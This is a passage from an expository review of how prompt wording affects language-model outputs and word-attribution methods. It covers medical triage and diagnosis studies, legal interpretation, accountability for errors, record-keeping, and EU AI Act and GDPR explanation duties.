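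A low correlation doesn't always mean the method is flawed, either. Scores from LIME and sampled Shapley values can vary between runs on the same text, which would lower the correlation even if the text weren't translated. The model may also process the two languages differently. Correlations were lower for Thai, Swahili and Urdu, and rose with the model's accuracy across the languages tested (r = 0.83).

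Zaman and Belinkov compared the attributions with words that people had highlighted, and the methods that matched best differed from those that did best on consistency. Someone who chooses a method because its highlights look sensible may therefore choose one that does worse on consistency. The results come from small classifiers, so the ranking may not hold for generative models.

### When methods disagree

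Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they may measure different things. In the snow example, leave-one-out shows that deleting either word alone changes nothing, while Shapley values show that the two words together account for the snow. A user who knows which of these facts matters can choose between the methods.

That defence works only if the difference comes from the question, not from a technical setting within the same method. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that even similar settings can produce different rankings. They used two ways of comparing a new output with the original, both based only on text, and the resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.75 on summaries and 0.83 on question answering. Neither is obviously the right way to measure a change in a summary, so a user has little basis for choosing between the rankings.

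Agreement between methods is only weak evidence that an attribution is right. Methods that delete words all create unnatural prompts, so they could all be wrong in the same way.

### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some attribution methods can't reliably show what would happen if part of the input changed, which many users want to know. The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, such as Shapley values and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output for the input and the average output for the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input's score depends only on its own function.

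A model with one input t shows the problem. Suppose t is 1 and the baseline is 0. With a single input, completeness forces the score to be f(1) − f(0), whatever happens in between:

| Model | f(0) | f(1) | Score | Slope at t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(t) = t | 0 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| f(t) = 3t − 2t² | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The two models have identical scores, but raising t slightly increases the first model's output and lowers the second's, so the score can't be used to predict the direction of the change.

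The theorem extends this to inputs with many parts. Suppose someone uses the score to decide which of two behaviours a model has near the input. Call the worst-case chance of recognising the first behaviour the specificity, and the worst-case chance of recognising the second the sensitivity. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

If a user correctly recognises the second of two behaviours at least 80% of the time, they will recognise the first no more than 20% of the time for some models that have it. They would do equally well by guessing the second behaviour 80% of the time without looking at the model.

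The theorem concerns the worst case, so attributions might be more reliable on trained models. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on small neural networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets, but not on language models. They used attributions to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input. Shapley values and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

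The theorem also assumes that each input can take many values, so it doesn't apply directly to methods that only switch words on and off. Completeness also requires scores to add up to a fixed total, which gSMILE's don't have to do. But the snow example shows a similar failure with on-off words, since each word has a Shapley value of a half although deleting it has no effect. Replacing words brings prompts closer to the theorem's setting, because one word can be replaced with thousands of others. For example, a score for "Palm Coast" measured against Seattle may not predict the effect of changing it to Miami.

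*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that attribution can fail even for very simple functions if several inputs are correlated, and proposes scoring groups of inputs instead. In the snow example, "snowy" and "winter" would share a single score of 1, which correctly predicts the effect of deleting both words but does not predict the effect of deleting only one.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. For a model whose output can't change too abruptly, they calculate how many queries are needed to detect a given sensitivity. By their formula, five random queries would have a 92% chance of detecting a 1% change in output when one input moves by up to 5%. Checking ten inputs jointly would take roughly 20,000 queries, because the query count grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

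### Predicting a wording that no one has tried

Someone who works with prompts can query the model directly by running the new wording instead of inferring its effect from a heat map. This is easy for one rewording but impossible for every phrasing users might type, so it would help if word scores carried over from one phrasing to another.

There is little evidence that an attribution for one wording of a prompt holds for other wordings. Dehghani compared a model's last-layer attention to "meaning" and "life" in ten sentences that asked for the meaning of life in different forms. "Life" tended to receive more attention in commands, while "meaning" often received as much or more in questions. Attention weights are an unreliable guide to influence, so these results are weak evidence of what drove the answers, but a heat map of one sentence would not have matched those of the others.

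If paraphrasing a sentence changes the attribution scores, the attribution may be unstable, or the model may really use the words differently in the new sentence. The second is possible even when the answer stays the same, because the earlier study of word interactions found that a small change of format can alter how a model combines words without changing its answer. This finding also weakens Zaman and Belinkov's premise that similar inputs with similar outputs should have similar explanations.

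Even perfectly faithful scores for one prompt contain no information about words that aren't in it, as the example of the three imaginary models at the start showed. Kalibhat and colleagues built plain-language rules for image generators that predicted the effects of edits well in tests, but they used experiments with many prompts to build them.

Researchers could test word scores in the same way. They would compute the scores on one prompt, use them to predict how much a set of natural rewordings will change the output, and then run those rewordings. The predictions would have to beat a simple guess of the same average effect for every rewording, and the output changes would have to exceed the noise floor. Neither gSMILE's evaluation nor the translation test includes such a comparison.

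## High-stakes decisions and accountability

When a model helps decide whether a patient needs a doctor, an answer that changes with the wording of the prompt can do harm, and someone may be held accountable for it. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have compared models' answers to the same case described in different words.

### Messages from patients

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) edited patients' messages without changing the clinical facts. They used 61 summaries of cancer patients, each with a question from the patient, and 147 health questions from Reddit. Five of the nine edits were mechanical: typing errors, extra spaces, exclamation marks, all capitals and all lower case. For the other four, Llama 3 8B swapped gender terms, removed them, or made the tone hesitant or colourful. Four models, including GPT-4, answered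 every version three times. Llama 3 8B then recorded whether each answer recommended that the patient manage at home, see a clinician or get some other clinical resource.

Some answers also change when the same message is run again, so the researchers subtracted that rate. After the subtraction, the edits changed the advice about managing at home in between 5.4% of cases, for capital letters, and 12.9%, for colourful language. The share of patients wrongly told to stay at home also rose by 1.8 to 5.9 percentage points, depending on the edit. Overall accuracy did not change, so a test of accuracy alone would have missed this increase. With extra spaces in the messages, the models made about 7% more errors for women than for men.

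The colourful versions were about 15% longer than the originals for the cancer patients and 10% longer for the Reddit questions, so they may have described worse symptoms as well as using livelier words. The study also didn't compare its edits with neutral paraphrases. Yang and colleagues made that comparison for four of the same kinds of edit, and found that most moved the answers no more than a paraphrase did. The 2025 results therefore show that wording affects medical advice, but not that a hesitant tone or a patient's gender has an effect beyond that of paraphrasing. Gourabathina and colleagues don't claim that any given edit will reliably push the advice in one direction.

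In a second experiment, the models had to diagnose 1,333 cases, either from a written description or in a simulated conversation. Seven of the edits lowered accuracy by 5 to 9 points in every format. Oddly, swapped genders, stray spaces and capital letters all reduced it by about the same amount. Something common to all the edited runs could explain part of the drop, and rerunning the unedited cases through the same steps would test this.

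In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models received summaries of clinical trials and a question framed positively ("Does X work for Y?") or negatively ("Does X not work for Y?"). The trials support the same conclusion under either framing. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified each answer by whether it reported a higher, lower, equal or uncertain outcome for the treatment.

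Two answers to the same positive question agreed in 76.2% of cases, while answers to a positive and a negative question agreed in 72.0%. Repetition alone therefore produced disagreement in nearly 24% of cases, and switching to a negative question added about 4 percentage points. Framing may not explain all of that increase, because the researchers repeated only the positive questions, and answers to negative ones may vary more between runs.

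The gap was wider in conversations of four turns, with 78.4% agreement between repeated conversations and 70.7% between positive and negative ones. These conversations added social pressure to the difference in wording, because the patient cited a friend's experience and then announced a decision. Using plain language instead of technical terms made no detectable difference. In practice it might, because a system that searches for its own evidence could find different documents for "womb cancer" and "uterine carcinosarcoma".

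### The same case in other words

Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, checked more thoroughly that their rewordings kept the original meaning. GPT-4o mini wrote ten versions of each of 200 medical questions, for example by expanding abbreviations or replacing clinical terms with everyday ones. The researchers filtered the versions using three models that detect whether one text follows from another, then had two model judges and a clinician review those that remained. Of the 2,000 versions, 1,761 passed. Sixteen open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters then answered the questions by choosing among five options. The researchers took each model's most probable letter as its answer, so random sampling did not affect the results.

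Rewording a question changed the answer 7 to 17% of the time, depending on the model and the set of questions. Between 15 and 37% of questions went from right to wrong, or the reverse, under at least one wording. If each of nine rewordings had an independent 12% chance of changing the answer, about 68% of questions would have at least one change. The observed range is lower partly because it excludes changes from one wrong answer to another, but the changes also seem to cluster on certain questions.

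Recasting the question and switching from clinical to everyday language were among the most disruptive changes, while abbreviations and passive voice mattered less. Models with extra medical training were not consistently steadier than general ones. A model's confidence was also a poor guide to its accuracy. On MedQA, Qwen 2.5 3B gave its answers an average probability of 90% but got only 40% right.

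Real patients' descriptions differ from a clinician's by more than a few terms. Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026), in *Same Illness, Different Voice*, had a model retell 1,000 MedQA cases in the voices of a clinician, a patient under financial strain, and a patient who talks about family and tradition. Across 12 open models, average accuracy was 63.5% for the clinical voice and 54.6% and 53.1% for the other two. In one case of frontotemporal dementia, the clinical version reads "no hallucinations", while the patient says, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there". Eight of 11 models correctly chose Pick's disease for the clinical version. For the patient's version, eight of 11 chose Lewy body dementia, which typically involves visual hallucinations.

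The patients' versions were more than twice as long as the clinical ones, and most added a relevant detail such as a home remedy. Singh and colleagues therefore checked subsets of the cases and found that a gap of 6.5 points remained in 106 questions where both patients' versions stated the age in figures and added at most one relevant detail. The generator had also accidentally attached the full original case to 84 of the financial-strain retellings, where the gap was 6.8 points. Missing facts can't explain the gap in those 84, but the extra details or the way the model generated the retellings might still explain it.

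An instruction to ignore the patient's manner of speaking removed only 14% of the gap. Having the model rewrite the account as a clinical case and then answer from the rewrite alone worked better, cutting the gap from 9.8 to 4.7 points and raising accuracy on the patients' versions by 3.9 points. However, the rewrites sometimes contained plausible details the model had invented. Training on paraphrases is another option. In *RetiJev* (2026), a small eye-disease model scored 99.6% on notes with familiar wording and 83.0% on reworded ones. After training on one paraphrase per case, it scored 99.5% on reworded notes.

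### Questions about medical images

Rewording questions about medical images can change many of a model's answers but barely affect its average accuracy. In *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026), rewording the question changed 5 to 22% of answers about BI-RADS category, which radiologists use to rate how suspicious a mammogram looks, and 3 to 38% of answers about breast density. Accuracy moved by at most 5.4 points because most of the changes were from one wrong answer to another.

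*What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) reports a similar pattern for four systems that answer questions about tissue slides. Paraphrasing changed 8 to 23% of answers, with no detectable effect on accuracy. The paper calls this instability disqualifying in a clinic, where the same case must get the same diagnosis. But a system can easily give steady answers if it hardly uses the image, and the steadiest system, SlideChat, did about as well when the researchers removed the slide or showed it the wrong one.

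These systems analyze images but don't edit them. Dehghani lists forensic image analysis among the fields where trust in a model is crucial, but tested image editors only on ordinary scenes. Those results don't show how rewording an instruction would affect the editing of forensic or medical images.

### Claims about adversarial prompts

In *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, Alkaeed (2026) warns that adversarial prompts can lead models to recommend wrong doses or leave out critical findings, but the main results concern ordinary rewording. Alkaeed tested five models on 100 questions from MedMCQA, a collection of medical exam questions. With the original prompts, 98–99% of responses were valid, compared with 93–95% when the sentence structure was changed.

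What counts as valid is unclear. The formula doesn't include correctness, but a wrong diagnosis counts as a failure in a worked example, and the figure is described as accuracy in the conclusion. An accuracy of 99% would be remarkable for GPT-3.5, one of the models tested. Two of the others, ClinicalBERT and BioBERT, are encoders, which turn text into vectors and don't normally write answers. Some of the substitutions also change the meaning, such as replacing "auscultation" (listening to sounds inside the body) with "stethoscope".

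For adversarial prompts, the paper illustrates dangerous advice about a blocked blood supply to a limb and reports scores for how similar answers stay as more words change. It gives no rate of harmful answers, so it doesn't show how often an attack would succeed.

### Stable answers can be wrong

*When Stability Fails* gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table of results from DESeq2, a standard statistical method for finding genes whose activity differs between two conditions. The models had to select or rank genes using only that table, and DESeq2's own selection served as the reference. The table below shows the overlap between the lists, measured by the Jaccard index.

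| Comparison | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the reference, strict threshold | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| With the reference, relaxed threshold | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| With the reference, 20 borderline genes | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Between repeated runs, 20 borderline genes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Between two wordings of a ranking prompt | 0.74 | 0.08 | 1.00 |

Claude Opus 4.5 was the most consistent model across runs and wordings, but its lists had no genes in common with the reference. Gemini 3 matched the reference perfectly on the borderline genes, but on a similar request it produced almost entirely different lists for two wordings that differed slightly in emphasis. Ten identical runs would have made all three models look reliable on the borderline task, even though GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 mostly chose the wrong genes.

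The zeros for Claude Opus 4.5 may come from a failure to receive or read the table properly rather than from poor statistical judgment. In another task, every run returned 20 gene names that were not in the table. The study also covers only one dataset. Still, checking each name against the table would have exposed the problem immediately, while more runs would not have.

### The meaning of legal texts

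Some judges have asked language models what the words in a legal text ordinarily mean. In *United States v. Deleon* (2024), Judge Kevin Newsom of a US appeals court asked three models about the phrase "physically restrained", ten times each, and found small differences between the replies. Repeating the question shows how much the replies vary when the wording stays the same, but not how the models would have answered if the question had been phrased differently.

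Jonathan Choi found in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025) that models' legal interpretations are highly sensitive to the prompt's phrasing. Purushothama, Waldon and Schneider found in *Not Ready for the Bench* (2025) that changing a question's format could lead a model to a very different conclusion, and that models' answers correlated only weakly to moderately with people's judgments. A lawyer who tries several phrasings and quotes only the most favorable answer could therefore mislead a court, even though the model did give that answer.

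### Who is answerable?

An output can depend on the developer that trained the model, the deployer that put it to use and the user who typed the request. The deployer's influence is easy to overlook because users often can't see the template the deployer puts around their request.

Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, kept the description of each patient fixed and changed only the instructions after it. One version required a single letter, from A for staying at home to D for going to an emergency department, while the other allowed a free answer. On 60 cases in everyday language, free answers were 16.7 percentage points more accurate than letters for Gemma 3 4B, but 10.0 points less accurate for Gemma 3 12B. In an earlier test by the same group on an asthma emergency, which the paper cites, GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models were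 right in 0 to 24% of runs when they had to choose a letter, and in 100% when they could answer freely. Two Claude models were no less accurate when they had to choose a letter.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues then trained probes on the models' internal activity. While the model processed the patient's description, the probes distinguished emergencies from other cases equally well under both formats. The signal was weaker when the model had to choose a letter. This suggests that the models represented the urgency and that the deployer's 50 or 60 tokens of instructions affected how they used it, although the researchers don't rule out other internal differences.

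It can be hard to divide the blame when several causes combine. Suppose a hospital's system gives this advice about one emergency:

| Patient's wording | Free-answer template | Letter template |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Go to emergency | Go to emergency |
| Colourful | Go to emergency | Wait two days |

The patient wrote in colourful language, the hospital used the letter template, and the system wrongly advised waiting. Either plain wording or the other template would have produced the right advice, so the patient and the hospital can each truthfully point to the other's choice. Changing one cause at a time would assign the whole error to each choice, and Shapley values would assign half to each, but neither result determines who should be held accountable.

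Responsibility should depend on who could have foreseen and prevented the failure. Patients can't know which phrasing suits a model and shouldn't have to. The hospital chose the template and could have tested it on messages in many styles, so it should be the first held responsible if the system fails on an ordinarily worded message. The developer should answer for known weaknesses it didn't disclose and for changing the model without telling the hospital. A user who deliberately manipulates the system bears more of the responsibility, but the hospital still shares it if it ignored a known attack.

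### What a reviewer needs on record

A reviewer can test these claims only if the deployer kept the right records.

| Record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The full prompt, with the template, earlier turns and any retrieved documents | Any of these can change the answer |
| Any rewritten version of the user's words | A rewrite can add invented details |
| The exact model version and its numerical precision | Two copies of a model can differ in sensitivity |
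| Temperature, seed if available, reasoning effort and number of answers generated | These affect how much the output varies by chance |
| The full output and what staff did with it | A rerun may not reproduce the output, and staff may have overruled it |
| All variants tested, including failures, with checks of their meaning and repeated runs | These show what the deployer knew before the error |

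Deployers often store a model's parameters with fewer bits to save memory, which can change how much the wording of a question affects the model's answers. Alkaeed and colleagues compared 4-bit and 16-bit versions of eight models. With 4 bits instead of 16, the share of questions that Llama 3.1 8B got right under some wordings and wrong under others rose from 12% to 20% on one question set. For Qwen 2.5 7B, that share fell from 25% to 18% on another set. The results of a developer's test of the 16-bit version therefore may not hold for the version a hospital runs.

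Even with complete records, a reviewer may not be able to reproduce an output exactly, because results can depend on how many other requests the server was handling. The reviewer can instead run the recorded prompt 100 times. If the harmful answer appears twice, the patient was unlucky, though a system that fails at that rate may still be unsafe. If it appears 95 times, chance was not the main cause, and the reviewer can change the patient's wording and the template separately to see which one mattered.

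These records contain sensitive health information, so the deployer also has to restrict access to them and decide how long to keep them. The EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep the automatically generated logs they control for at least six months, but a patient may complain much later than that.

### What EU law asks for

The EU AI Act places most duties on a system's provider, which develops the system or has it developed, and offers or uses it under its own name. The duties below apply to high-risk systems. A hospital that turns a general-purpose model into a high-risk triage tool can become its provider under Article 25, and would then have to meet both these duties and a deployer's.

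Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must state the accuracy and robustness that the provider has tested, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect them. Everyday language seems to be such a circumstance if the provider knows that it lowers accuracy.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, including those that arise from its interaction with people. It must also resist outsiders' attempts to manipulate it, such as inputs designed to cause mistakes. However, the article sets no limit on how many answers may change with the wording. A provider could therefore report a stable average accuracy for a system that,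 like some mammography models, changes a fifth of its answers when the wording changes. Reporting the share of cases that the system gets right under every tested wording would be more informative.

Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer. It applies when a decision based on a high-risk system has legal or similarly significant effects on them, and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the uses listed in Annex III, including hiring, credit scoring and emergency triage. It doesn't cover a diagnostic tool that counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device.

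The 2026 Omnibus, a law that amends the Act, has postponed these duties. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the duties for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Article 86 is in a separate part of the Act, but it depends on the definition of a high-risk system, so it will presumably have little practical effect before December 2027.

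The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in case C-203/22 on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer in Austria a contract for €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data. A complex formula is not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

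The ruling partly accepts explanations of what change would have altered the result. It says a national court could find it sufficient to tell people how far different personal data would have led to a different outcome. The ruling doesn't require this kind of explanation or say that one will always be enough.

### Could word scores meet these duties?

A heat map of word-level attributions is short and easy to read, and a deployer can produce one without access to the model's weights. It can show that an answer seems to depend on something irrelevant, such as a patient's exclamation marks. This would help staff to interpret the output, as Article 13 intends. The contrastive methods described earlier, which search for a small edit that changes the answer, come close to the kind of explanation the court said could suffice.

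But the court asked for the principles actually applied, and attribution scores often fail tests of whether they reflect what drove the output. They also explain only the model's output, whereas Article 86 concerns a decision that may also depend on a bank's lending rules or a doctor's judgment. A heat map that highlights the instruction "answer with one letter" could be accurate without helping an applicant understand why a bank refused a loan.

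An edit that changes the answer is more useful, but it needs the same controls as any other test of wording. Suppose a model approves a loan in 5 of 100 runs when the applicant's monthly income is €2,400, and in 90 of 100 when it is €2,600. Telling the applicant that another €200 would probably have changed the result seems fair if paraphrasing the original application gives only 8 approvals in 100 runs. If it gives 60, the applicant's phrasing also had a large effect, and an explanation that mentions only income is misleading.

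If a bank's system led it to refuse a loan because of the applicant's wording, the bank could truthfully give that as the cause, but could not defend it as a reason for refusal. The bank would have to fix the system or stop relying on it for the decision.

Word scores are even less useful for Article 15, because scores for one prompt can't show how the system responds to wordings no one has tried. To show robustness, a provider has to test those wordings directly. Attribution can help choose which ones to test, for example by identifying a phrase that seems to matter more than it should.
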